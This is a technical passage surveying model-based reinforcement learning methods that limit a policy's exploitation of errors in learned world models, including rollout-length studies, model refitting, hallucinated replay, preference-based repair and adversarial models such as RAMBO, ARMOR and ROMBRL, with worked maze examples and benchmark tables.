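where ε is the critic's error at the last state and each δ is the error left over from fitting the critic at one step. At γ = 0.99, 95% of ε remains after five steps, but less than 1% remains after 500. The formula measures error relative to the model's own returns, so it leaves out the model's errors, which longer rollouts make worse.

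The NEUBAY algorithm uses an ensemble of 100 models and keeps the same model for a whole rollout. It has no uncertainty penalty and no fixed limit on rollout length. Each rollout continues until the episode ends or the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. The models also rescale their internal signals at every step, which stops the predicted states from growing without limit. Rollouts commonly lasted between 64 and 512 steps.

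Ni and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that rollouts stopped earlier. The table shows average scores on two sets of simulated walking and running tasks.

| Disagreement at which a rollout stops | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest in the recorded data | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

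Stopping rollouts earlier should have made the simulated data more accurate, but the scores collapsed and the critic's estimates rose far above the policies' actual returns. The comparison somewhat favours long rollouts because the researchers had tuned the other settings for the highest threshold, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

NEUBAY came close to the best penalised method, which averaged 83.6 on the D4RL tasks. On AntMaze, where an ant must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal, NEUBAY scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best method that uses a model. Adding a penalty made its AntMaze results worse but nearly doubled its score on one Hopper dataset, from 54 to 106. The researchers chose settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, so these scores may be higher than a designer working purely offline could expect.

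Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, a 2026 method that simulates complete episodes of up to 1,000 steps and keeps an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong. With a weak penalty, overly long rollouts could lower performance because nothing stopped the model's errors from accumulating.

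## Refitting the model as the policy changes

Uncertainty penalties and short rollouts limit the harm from a model's errors but don't correct them. An agent that can return to the real environment can correct them by running each new policy there and refitting the model to the results. When a policy exploits an error in the model, running it in the real environment also collects the data needed to fix that error.

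### Closing one hole at a time

Suppose a learned model of the maze has holes in two walls that are actually solid. The route through hole A reaches the exit in four moves and the route through hole B in six, while the real corridor takes twelve. Each refit corrects only the transitions that the robot has just tried.

| Round | Route that ranks first in the model | Predicted return | Real return |
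|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through hole A | 0.729 | 0 |
| 2 | Through hole B | 0.590 | 0 |
| 3 | Corridor | 0.314 | 0.314 |

The robot crashes twice before it takes the corridor. After that, the model can still be wrong about much of the maze, as long as it is right about the routes it predicts are best.

The old data matter as much as the new. If the designer fitted each model only to the latest run, the third model's training data would include the crash at B but not the crash at A. Hole A could then reopen, and the robot might alternate between the two holes indefinitely.

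*Rollback* argues that a fixed world model is good enough to evaluate policies but not to train them, because an improving policy moves into the states where the model has the least data. *Rollback* and *WoVR* (2026) therefore refit video models of robots during policy training, and *CoMAP* (2026) trains a world model together with a language-model agent.

### What refitting guarantees

Control engineers have long refitted models by hand when a controller performed badly. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee:

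1. Find a good policy in the current model.
2. Collect real transitions, half of them by running this policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations.
3. Refit the model to all the transitions so far and return to step 1.

The guarantee compares the trained policies with any other policy π. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and h is the effective horizon, then

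return of π − return of the best trained policy ≤ planning error + 2cγh²ε

The planning error is how far, on average, the trained policies fall short of π inside the models. ε is the average probability that each round's model assigns to wrong next states on the data collected in that round. c describes how well the exploration data cover π. If π makes a certain move 10% of the time and that move makes up only 2% of the exploration data, c is at least 5.

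For a model fitted once to exploration data, the bound has c + ĉ in place of 2c, where ĉ describes how well those data cover the trained policy. If the data contain no move into the faulty wall, ĉ is infinite for a policy that makes that move, and the bound guarantees nothing. Refitting removes ĉ because half of each round's data come from the trained policy.

The guarantee holds even if every model is imperfect. With a suitable fitting method, ε approaches the error of the single model that best fits the data from all the rounds. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the loop either finds a good policy or shows that no model of the chosen type fits the combined data well, so the designer needs a better type. By contrast, a model fitted only once can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy.

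However, the guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last one. It also doesn't prevent crashes during training. The maze robot's first two policies fail completely, which may be acceptable for a cheap robot but not for a helicopter.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using linear models that could not represent its motion exactly. In the hovering task, they tried three sources of exploration data, with and without a delay in the controls. Refitting produced a good policy with all three sources, while fitting a model only to exploration data worked with just one source, both with and without the delay.

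They also tested an older method that refits the model but uses the expert only in the first round. It improved the initial policy and then stopped improving. With 100 transitions per round, the expert's share of the data falls to 2% after 50 rounds. A model that can't fit all the data will then become less accurate in the expert's states in order to predict the current policy's states slightly better, so the planner may never find that the expert's behaviour is better. Taking half the data from exploration in every round prevents this.

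### A game between the policy and the model

In this loop, the policy determines which data the model has to fit, and the model determines which policy looks best. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game with two players. The policy player chooses π to maximise the return in the model:

max over π of J_model(π)

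The model player chooses the transition model T̂ to minimise its prediction error on the policy player's real data:

min over T̂ of E[KL(T(· | s, a), T̂(· | s, a))], with (s, a) drawn from π's visits in the real environment

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the predicted distribution of next states matches the true one, and it grows as the model assigns less probability to the next states that actually occur. The model player is trained only to predict accurately, unlike in games where the model is trained to work against the policy.

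The players are at an approximate equilibrium if neither can gain much by changing its choice alone. Suppose the model player's error is at most ε_M and no other policy does better in the model by more than ε_π. The policy's real return then falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

ε_π + h²√ε_M + h·D

D measures how much the best policy's visits in the real environment differ from its visits in the model. More computation can reduce the first term, more data can reduce the second if the model is flexible enough, and the third depends on exploration.

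At such an equilibrium, the policy gains little from the model's errors, because the model is accurate where the policy goes and predicts its return about correctly. But the policy may still be far from the best. Suppose the maze has an open door that allows a much better, four-move route, but the model has a wall there. The corridor is then the best route in the model, and a robot that takes it never collects data about the door, so neither the model nor the policy changes. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states where possible, so that the model has data on more of the environment.

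An equilibrium also doesn't make the whole model safe. It only means that the policy player has settled on a policy whose return the model predicts well. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a model with any error that affects returns will still rank some pair of policies wrongly if the set of policies is large enough. If the designer changes the reward, the policy search may move to a part of the model that no real run has tested.

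### Why one player should move slowly

The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to update both players, the policy and the model, at the same time, each responding to the other's previous version. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried two forms of this. In gradient descent ascent, each player takes one small step, which uses data inefficiently because the policy improves only slightly before the agent collects more. In best response, each player optimises fully against the other. A large change in the policy then takes it away from the data the model was fitted to, and a large change in the model can make the next policy very different.

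They instead used a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader takes small steps, and the follower adapts almost completely after each one. The leader's objective then gives a single measure of progress, which a game with simultaneous moves lacks. An exact update for the leader would include a term for how its choice changes the follower's response, but they left it out to simplify the computation.

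Either player can lead, which gives two algorithms:

| | Policy as leader (PAL) | Model as leader (MAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update | A small step | Full optimisation in the current model |
| Model update | A close fit to the latest policy's data | A cautious update, usually on all data so far |
| Recovered faster after | A change in the robot's body | A change in the goal |

Ross and Bagnell's loop is a case of MAL. In PAL, the model needs to be accurate only near the current policy, and small policy updates keep the next policy close to the data collected with the current one. When PAL discards old data, a model error that had been corrected may return, but the policy can't move far towards exploiting it before the model is refitted.

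The researchers compared the four algorithms on simulated tasks with a three-fingered claw, a four-legged robot, a robot arm and a robot hand that turns a pen. PAL and MAL improved almost steadily on all of them, and PAL learned faster. Gradient descent ascent eventually reached a success rate near 100%, but it learned much more slowly and its performance fluctuated. Best response made no consistent progress. All four algorithms used ensembles and the same basic method of policy learning, so the differences probably come from the size and order of the players' updates.

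On standard MuJoCo tasks, PAL needed about half as much data as MBPO, although the two also use different policy-learning algorithms. PAL and MAL worked with rollouts of hundreds of steps, which Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute to the two players' updates limiting distribution shift.

To test when each algorithm is preferable, they changed either the robot arm or its task partway through training. When they changed the length of the forearm, PAL recovered faster because it fitted the new data and dropped the old, which described a different arm. When they moved the targets to another region, MAL recovered faster because its model was accurate over a wider area. They recommend PAL where the dynamics drift and MAL where the task changes, but each recommendation rests on one experiment with the same arm.

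### Optimising less in a wrong model

MAL looks for the best policy in every model, including the early ones with the most errors. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, argue that this is wasteful and encourages exploitation. Their "lazy" method, LAMPS, keeps Ross and Bagnell's loop but replaces full optimisation with a more limited goal. It looks for a policy that makes the following quantity small on average over the exploration states:

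max over a of Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the model's predicted return for the current policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the predicted return if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The quantity is therefore the most the agent could gain in the model by changing one action. Full optimisation has to make this gain small in every state the policy reaches in the model, including states it reaches only because of the model's errors.

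If the exploration data follow the maze's corridor and the hole is some distance away, LAMPS does not optimise the robot's behaviour near the hole. LAMPS could still exploit a hole right beside the corridor, because changing one action would be enough to reach it.

On the simulated helicopter, LAMPS learned a better policy than Ross and Bagnell's method from the same data, with far fewer calls to the planner. Vemula and colleagues also compared LAMPS on MuJoCo tasks with a version of MBPO that fitted its model to the same exploration data. LAMPS found better policies with fewer real steps, especially on the humanoid. It matched or beat this version of MBPO even when MBPO made twice as many policy updates.

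LAMPS also did much better in a maze where the agent received a reward only at the goal. The researchers say this is because LAMPS does not exploit the model's errors away from the exploration data. That is plausible, but the exploration data included some expert trajectories, and optimising the policy along these would help in such a maze even if the model had no errors.

A second version, LAMPS-MM, also changes how the model is fitted. It ignores a wrong prediction if the predicted and real next states are equally valuable. For a real next state s′, it minimises

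|V(s′) − average V of the next states that the model predicts|

In one test, the algorithm chose between two models. One was wrong only about the most important decision, and the other was right about that decision but wrong everywhere else. Fitting by likelihood always chose the first, while LAMPS-MM chose the second more often. LAMPS-MM is hard to apply to large problems because it needs accurate values for the current policy in the model.

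Both versions rely heavily on the exploration data. Poor coverage multiplies both the policy's optimisation error and the model's prediction error, whereas in Ross and Bagnell's bound it multiplies only the prediction error. A designer without good demonstrations may therefore do better with full optimisation.

### Training a model on its own mistakes

Refitting to real transitions teaches a model what follows a real state. During a rollout, however, the model's inputs are its own predictions, which may look like nothing in the data. Talvitie, in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), addressed this with *hallucinated replay*. The program runs the model alongside a real sequence of actions. If the model has reached state z while the real environment is in state s, ordinary training uses the first of these examples and hallucinated replay uses the second:

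(s, a) → s′
(z, a) → s′

The model thereby learns to return to the real course of events after a mistake.

The test was a small game called Mini-Golf, in which the agent hits a ball that knocks down a wall, bounces back and rolls towards a pit with a sliding cover. The agent has to time the shot so that the cover is over the pit when the ball arrives. The model predicted each pixel from a patch of nearby pixels that was slightly too small to show whether the ball was about to hit the wall. Eventually it predicted a stray black pixel beside the ball. Its training data contained no such images, so it made more errors, and its predictions soon stopped resembling the game.

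With ordinary training, the planner did no better than random play. With hallucinated replay, the model still produced the stray pixel but had learned that lone black pixels turn white, and planning became nearly perfect. Its one-step predictions from real images were no more accurate than before, and in one variant they were much less accurate. This is an example of objective mismatch, because anyone choosing between the models by one-step accuracy, the usual measure, would have picked the one that was useless for planning.

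Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the error on such pairs bounds planning error more tightly than ordinary one-step error does, provided the environment is deterministic and the actions in rollouts don't depend on the state. The method breaks down when the environment is random. Suppose a coin lands heads in the real environment and tails in a perfect model. The model then correctly predicts that its coin will stay tails, but training counts this as an error because the real coin shows heads.

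Ordinary training had produced useless rollouts in the version of Shooter where the targets' centres moved from side to side, but hallucinated replay worked there. However, after a long rollout, the model's image might contain no targets while the real one still did. Training on that pair teaches the model that targets can appear from nowhere, which causes worse errors in later rollouts. When the centres stayed still, a single model trained on rollouts of up to 15 steps got worse as the rollouts lengthened, even though a perfect model was possible. Talvitie avoided this by training a separate model for each step of the rollout. Short training rollouts also helped, but without a guarantee.

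Hallucinated replay seems safest when the model's mistakes don't resemble any real state. A lone black pixel never occurs in Mini-Golf, so the correction doesn't conflict with any real data. In the maze, a model with a hole in the wall puts the robot behind the wall, which is an ordinary square. If the real robot is still in front of the wall, hallucinated replay would teach the model that a robot behind the wall can move back through it.

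### Repairing a model from preferences

All these methods need real transitions, which an offline learner can't collect. *RENEW* (July 2026) instead repairs a model by asking people which of two imagined rollouts looks more physically realistic. Most people can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't control the robot themselves. The question has to be about realism because someone asked which rollout does the task better might choose the one that takes a shortcut through the wall, which would reinforce the exploit.

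The model's log-likelihood for a rollout σ is the sum of its log-probabilities for each transition:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

The probability that the model assigns to a preference for σ₀ over σ₁ is then

P(σ₀ preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

Training minimises −log P for the rollout that the judge chose. Suppose the model gives the move through the wall a probability of 0.8 and staying put a probability of 0.2. When the judge compares these two single transitions, the formula gives staying put a 0.2 chance of being preferred. If the judge chooses it, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability of staying put to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.11.

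A preference label contains much less information than a recorded transition, which gives the whole next state. Models trained from scratch needed about a million preference labels to reach errors comparable to those of models trained on a thousand transitions. In a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, the million labels gave a much lower error, but in the box-pushing game Sokoban the two errors were nearly equal.

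*RENEW* reduces the effort by starting from a trained model and requesting feedback on its most doubtful predictions. It measures how much an ensemble of three models disagrees in each state, and is more likely to select states with more disagreement. It then picks a random action, samples several possible next states from the model, and requests a judgment of which is most plausible. After each round of training, it measures the disagreement again.

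In the maze experiments, each ensemble member started with 500 recorded transitions, and the repair used 1,600 labels. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

| Maze | Before repair | States chosen uniformly | States chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
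| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the 10×10 maze, preferences about uniformly chosen states accounted for more than half of the improvement. Choosing states by disagreement gave a clear further gain in the two smaller mazes, but in the larger mazes the gain was about 2 percentage points and within the margin of error.

The choice of states also affected what the model forgot. *RENEW* assumes that the original training data are unavailable for the repair, so it can't mix old data with new as Ross and Bagnell do. In Sokoban, 100,000 labels on uniformly chosen states made the trained model worse, while the same number on states chosen by disagreement reduced its error by about a third. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, however, uniform choice gave lower errors when each question compared two candidates. Disagreement also can't direct questions to an error that all the ensemble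 members share.

The experiments used a program instead of people to label the pairs. It had access to the true transitions and always chose the prediction closer to the truth, even when the difference was too small for a person to see. The researchers measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement, but didn't train policies in the repaired models to see whether exploitation decreased.

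## World models trained as adversaries of the policy

A fixed dataset usually fits more than one model. If no recorded move touched the maze wall, a model with a hole in the wall explains the logs as well as a model without one. The *maximin* approach judges every policy by the lowest return it would get in any model consistent with the data, and chooses the policy for which that return is highest:

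max over π of min over T̂ in M of J(π, T̂)

M is the set of allowed models and J is the expected return. The policy gains nothing from a false hole in the wall if M also contains a model with a solid wall. Algorithms usually treat the problem as a game between the policy and an opponent that controls the model. This opponent tries to lower the return, whereas the model player in the game that Rajeswaran and colleagues studied tries to predict accurately.

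Suppose a robot can take a shortcut or a long way round, and two models fit its data:

| Route | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 14 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Long way | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The shortcut has the higher average return, but maximin selects the long way, which returns 8 less than the shortcut if model 1 is true and 5 more if model 2 is true. A designer who weighted the models by their probabilities would choose the shortcut whenever model 1 had a probability above 5/13, or about 38%. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it would select the long way even if model 1 were 99% certain. This makes sense if a return of 0 means a wrecked robot rather than a wasted minute.

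### Robust decision processes

A designer can check every combination of two routes and two models. But the maze has 400 transitions, and if each had only two possible outcomes, there would be 2⁴⁰⁰ models. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for finding the maximin policy without listing the models. *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022), a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes their framework, the *robust Markov decision process*, which replaces the known transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* of possible ones.

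The assumption that makes the problem solvable is that the set is *rectangular*. This means that the opponent's choice for one state and action never limits its choice for another. The worst-case value of each state then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of E V(s′)]

where P(s, a) contains the allowed distributions over the next state s′. A program can start from any guess for V and apply this formula repeatedly. As Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, explain, each application shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the values converge to a single solution. In the maze, the opponent makes the robot stay in front of the doubtful wall, because that is worth less than getting through. The corridor then ranks first.

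Rectangularity also lets the opponent vary the environment in ways that the real world can't. Suppose a course has one stretch that needs a grippy floor and another that needs a slippery one. If the real floor is the same throughout, a real robot always manages one of the two stretches. A rectangular opponent can make the floor slippery under the first and grippy under the second, so the robot fails on both. Domain randomisation usually keeps the same floor for a whole episode, which Kim and Sreenath describe as a weaker form of uncertainty.

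### Choosing the worst ensemble member

Foffano's algorithm, REAL, builds its uncertainty set from an ensemble of three networks. The agent collects real transitions, refits the networks, and then trains inside them against an opponent that is rewarded for lowering the agent's return. At every simulated step, the opponent observes the state and the agent's action and chooses which network predicts the next state. If one network predicts a solid wall, the opponent can choose that network on every attempt, so the shortcut returns 0, whereas switching networks at random would eventually let the robot through.

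REAL learned faster than an agent without an opponent on Frozen Lake, a slippery 4×4 grid with holes in the ice. It earned much higher returns on cart-pole and had a slight early advantage on a pendulum task. Foffano credits the opponent alone for the improvement, but much of the gain on cart-pole may have come from switching networks rather than from choosing the worst one. An opponent that chose networks at random 90% of the time eventually led to about the same return. The comparison agent also averaged the networks' predictions, which Kurutach and colleagues had found does not prevent overfitting.

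One Frozen Lake example also shows that the true probability can lie outside an ensemble's range. After 900 real samples, all three networks predicted a more than 90% chance that a certain move would land the agent in a hole, when the true chance was 20%. The opponent learned to choose the network that predicted almost no chance of progress, which made an already far too pessimistic prediction slightly worse.

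Kim and Sreenath use a softer opponent, which changes the weights of several simulators instead of always choosing the worst. In their algorithm, RAPO, simulator k receives a weight proportional to

ρₖ · exp(−βvₖ)

Here ρₖ is the original weight of simulator k, vₖ is the policy's estimated value in that simulator, and β controls how strongly the opponent favours simulators where that value is low. The program sets β so that the weights stay within a chosen distance of the original ones. In the two-route example, the shortcut still beats the other route if the opponent can give model 2 a weight of at most 61%, but not if it can go to 62%.

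RAPO was tested on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable, with the load at least twice as heavy and the cable at least twice as long as in training. Its average tracking error was 9.4 centimetres, against 14.6 for ordinary randomisation, and it never crashed in 20 flights. RAPO also steers its value estimates towards bad outcomes at each step, so the reweighting accounts for only part of the improvement. Its simulators were copies of one physics engine with different parameters, so the opponent could not choose an effect that the engine left out.

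### RAMBO

RAMBO, an offline method from *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), changes the model itself during policy training. Its theoretical form allows any model whose predictions on the recorded transitions stay close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model, whatever it predicts elsewhere. Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun had already proved that the policy with the best worst-case return over such a set of models is, with high probability, about as good as any policy the data cover, but they gave no practical algorithm.

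RAMBO approximates the solution in four steps:

1. Fit an ensemble to the data in the usual way and keep the best five networks.
2. Run the policy in the model for 2 or 5 steps from recorded states.
3. Update the policy and the critic 1,000 times, using recorded and simulated transitions equally.
4. Update the model 1,000 times to lower the policy's value while still fitting the data, then return to step 2.

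To lower the value, the model update needs to know how the value changes with the model's parameters. Rigter and colleagues derive this gradient:

∇V = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇ log T̂(s′, r | s, a)]

The first bracket is positive when a simulated outcome is better than the critic expected. Moving against the gradient makes such outcomes less likely and disappointing ones more likely. The full loss for the model is

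λV − average of log T̂(s′, r | s, a) over the recorded transitions

and RAMBO normally uses λ = 0.0003.

A simplified case shows why λ has to be so small. Suppose one move makes up a share f of the data and always has the same good outcome. The model gives that outcome probability p, and the policy's value equals p. The loss for this move is λp − f log p, which is lowest at p = f/λ, or at p = 1 if f is larger than λ. With λ = 0.0003, p stays at 1 for any move that makes up more than 0.03% of the data. With λ = 0.1, p falls to 0.1 for a move that makes up 1% of the data. If f = 0, as for the move into the maze wall, training drives p to zero for any positive λ, and a smaller λ only slows the fall.

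The table gives average scores on D4RL. RAMBO's main results use the best of three settings for each dataset, chosen by testing the policies in the real task.

| Method | 12 walking and running datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 69 | 11 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen without real trials | 65 | 6 |
| RAMBO without the adversary | 58 | 8 |
| MOReL | 64 | 0 |
| MOPO | 34 | 0 |

Removing the adversary lowered the average score on the 12 walking and running datasets by 11 points. But λ = 0, one of the three settings, turns the adversary off, and it was the best choice on four of those datasets and four of the six mazes. On AntMaze, the best method without a dynamics model averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that methods with a model may do badly there because their policies are too aggressive and run into walls.

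RAMBO introduces its pessimism gradually, because it starts from an ordinary model. COMBO lowers the critic's estimates on simulated data. In a small test with one action to choose, COMBO created false peaks in the value function where the policy could get stuck. RAMBO got stuck less often and scored 1.49, compared with 1.41 for COMBO.

### Keeping the adversary in check

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested RAMBO with five values of λ in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. On a HalfCheetah dataset, value estimates were much the same with λ at 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates fell without limit, and at 0.1 the adversary's gradient exploded and training collapsed. A designer therefore has little room to choose a λ that gives the adversary a noticeable effect without ruining training.

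Their replacement, ROMI, controls pessimism by distance. If the opponent can move each next state s′ by at most ξ, the worst expected value is

E[min over ŝ within ξ of s′ of V(ŝ)]

ROMI adds noise to each recorded next state, finds the noisy sample with the lowest value, and trains the model to predict a state of about that value. This alone would let the model predict the wrong state as long as its value was right. ROMI therefore fits the model to real transitions, and a second network learns how to weight each transition so that the predictions have the required values. Without this weighting, prediction errors grew and performance fell.

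Training on the same HalfCheetah dataset stayed stable for ξ between 0.01 and 10, and a larger ξ gave lower value estimates. ROMI averaged 79 on the 12 walking and running datasets, compared with 67 for RAMBO in the same comparison. But ROMI applies its pessimism directly only to recorded transitions and relies on the network to extend it to others. In the maze, no recorded transition runs into the wall, so the loss doesn't force the model to close the hole.

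The same need for restraint arises when the roles are reversed. *PROWL* (2026) trains a policy to find actions that a world model predicts badly, so that the model can learn from them. With a weak constraint, the policy took to thrashing the camera about, which the model could in principle learn to predict but which took capacity away from useful situations. (A security paper, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues' *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), uses "adversarial" in another sense, for defending a model against attackers.)

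### Pessimism relative to a reference policy

A company that wants to improve a working controller may care less about the worst possible return than about doing worse than it does now. ARMOR, by Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compares the new policy with a reference policy in the same model:

max over π of min over T̂ in M of [J(π, T̂) − J(π_ref, T̂)]

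The reference policy always scores 0 by this measure, so the best policy scores at least 0 even in the worst model. If M contains the true environment, that policy does at least as well there as the reference policy. This holds even if the reference policy did not collect the data and does things that never appear in it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five squares. The agent starts in the middle, earns a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, and has data only from going left. An agent trained with ordinary pessimism goes left because the right is unknown. If the reference policy goes right, ARMOR's opponent chooses a model in which going right earns a high reward, since that makes going left look worst by comparison. The agent can then match the reference policy only by going right too.

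In the two-route example, ARMOR keeps whichever route the reference takes:

| Reference | Alternative | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | Shortcut | +8 | −5 | −5 |
| Shortcut | Long way | −8 | +5 | −8 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR cannot improve on a policy that is optimal in at least one allowed model. This seriously limits its use for preventing exploitation. The route through the hole in the maze wall is optimal in the model that has the hole, so if a designer supplied that route as the reference, ARMOR would keep it.

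The practical algorithm trains one dynamics model and two critics to make the policy look worse than the reference policy while staying consistent with the data. Their learning rate is 1,000 times the policy's, so that they can nearly finish adapting to the policy before it changes. The guarantee fails if these adversaries are too weak.

To test the guarantee, the researchers used 14 datasets with a reference policy that imitated an expert. For a range of settings, ARMOR performed at least as well as the reference, within the margin of error, on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. ARMOR's policy learned only a correction to the reference's actions, which probably also helped keep its performance close to the reference's.

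ARMOR averaged 88 on nine walking and running datasets when used as an ordinary offline method, with a copy of the recorded behaviour as the reference. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced relative pessimism with a method called ATAC, which also averaged 88. ATAC has an adversarial critic but no dynamics model, so ARMOR's adversarial model did not raise the average on these tasks.

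### When the players take turns

RAMBO's policy and model take turns to improve, each treating the other as fixed. This need not converge. Suppose the policy has one setting, x, the model has one setting, y, and the return is x·y. The policy changes x to raise the return and the model changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take a step of size η at once, then

x_new = x + ηy
y_new = y − ηx

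and x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round. This is the same arithmetic by which the explicit Euler method adds energy to a simulated spring. If the players alternate, they circle the solution without getting closer.

A policy that anticipates the response does better. If the model can choose any y between −1 and 1, its most harmful choice always brings the return down to −|x|. The policy can then see that moving x towards 0 helps. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, build this anticipation into an algorithm called ROMBRL. They set up a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader and the model as follower. (*Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (2023) had already cast pessimistic offline learning as a leader–follower game.) The policy's parameters θ move in the direction

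∇_θ J − (∇²_φθ L)ᵀ (∇²_φ L)⁻¹ ∇_φ J

where φ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss that the model minimises. The first term raises the return in the current model. The rest estimates how the model would shift in response to a change of policy and how that shift would affect the return.

L contains the return plus λ times the amount by which the model exceeds its allowed distance from the fitted model. Unlike RAMBO, ROMBRL adjusts λ during training, raising it when the model is outside the allowed set and lowering it otherwise. Its full update also accounts for how λ will respond. The model has to learn fastest and the policy slowest. ROMBRL's convergence theorem applies only when training starts close enough to a solution, and that solution may be only a local optimum.

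On one Walker2d dataset, taking turns gave the lowest return. Anticipating the model's response with λ fixed raised the return only slightly, but also accounting for changes in λ raised it a great deal. Most of the benefit in this test came from handling the set's limits properly.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the policies could tolerate 5% random noise in each change of state. The table gives average scores on nine walking and running datasets. CQL is an offline method without a dynamics model.

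| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE (uncertainty penalty) | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |

ROMBRL scored about 3 points lower than MOBILE without noise and 8 points higher with it. Noise lowered RAMBO's score more than MOBILE's, so a worst-case objective doesn't guarantee robustness by itself. The noiseless scores of the other methods came from a public repository, so differences between training runs may explain part of their decline.

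ROMBRL also had the lowest average error in three tasks of controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, at 47 compared with 68 for CQL and 156 for MOBILE. The reactor was simulated by an ensemble of neural networks fitted to data from a real machine, so these results don't show how the policies would perform on the machine itself.

### Choosing the set of models

All these guarantees assume that the set of models contains the true environment. Suppose that in every allowed model of the maze, the robot gets through the wall on at least one attempt in five. The shortcut's worst return is then 0.52, higher than the corridor's 0.314, so maximin chooses the shortcut and the real robot stays stuck at the wall.

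A larger set of models is more likely to include the true one but makes the policy more conservative. If the opponent can also block the corridor, both routes have a worst-case return of 0, so the robot gains nothing in the worst case by leaving the start. ARMOR is less sensitive to this problem because it falls back on the reference policy instead of on inaction.

The form of the limit matters as well as its size. ROMBRL limits the average KL divergence between the opponent's model and the fitted one over the recorded data. With 10,000 transitions and a limit of 0.01, the divergences can add up to 100. Lowering an outcome's probability from 100% to 1% adds log 100, or about 4.6, to that total, so the opponent can do this to 21 recorded transitions and leave the rest unchanged. Distorting one transition also leaves less room to distort others, so the set of allowed models isn't rectangular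 and the simple formula for worst-case values no longer applies.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for a limit of ε, the policy's shortfall from any policy that the data cover well is at most proportional to

h² · √(4ε + a term that shrinks with more data)

They also calculate how large ε has to be for the set to contain the truth. For continuous states, that calculation assumes every recorded combination of state and action occurs many times, but a robot almost never repeats one exactly. In practice the designer has to tune ε, and Chen and colleagues found that the right value depends on how much disturbance the policy will face.

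### Comparison with uncertainty penalties

An adversarial model doesn't need an estimate of its own uncertainty, which is its main theoretical advantage over MOPO and MOReL. Its advantage on benchmarks is less clear. The table gives average scores on the same nine types of dataset, without added noise.

| Method | Source of pessimism | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, as reported by Rigter and colleagues | Penalty | 41 |
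| MOPO, as reported by Qiao and colleagues | Penalty | 78 |
| MOReL | Cut-off | 73 |
| RAMBO | Adversarial model | 84 |
| ARMOR | Adversarial model, relative to a reference | 88 |
| ROMBRL | Adversarial model, policy as leader | 93 |
| ROMI | Adversarial values within a distance | 96 |
| MOBILE, as reported by Qiao and colleagues | Penalty | 85 |
| MOBILE, as reported by Chen and colleagues | Penalty | 96 |

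MOPO's score nearly doubles between the two reports, so RAMBO's large lead in 2022 reflects how researchers ran MOPO as much as the value of an adversary. Qiao and colleagues report MOBILE's scores after 1 million training steps, although its developers used 3 million. Chen and colleagues report a higher score for MOBILE, about the same as ROMI's.

These scores also don't distinguish protection against model errors from protection against critic errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues found that short rollouts can make a critic's estimates grow without limit even when the model is perfect. An adversary that lowers simulated values would curb this growth whether or not the policy was exploiting the model. RAMBO and ROMI both use short rollouts, so some of their gains may have come from curbing the critic's errors.

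## Video world models used to train robots and game agents

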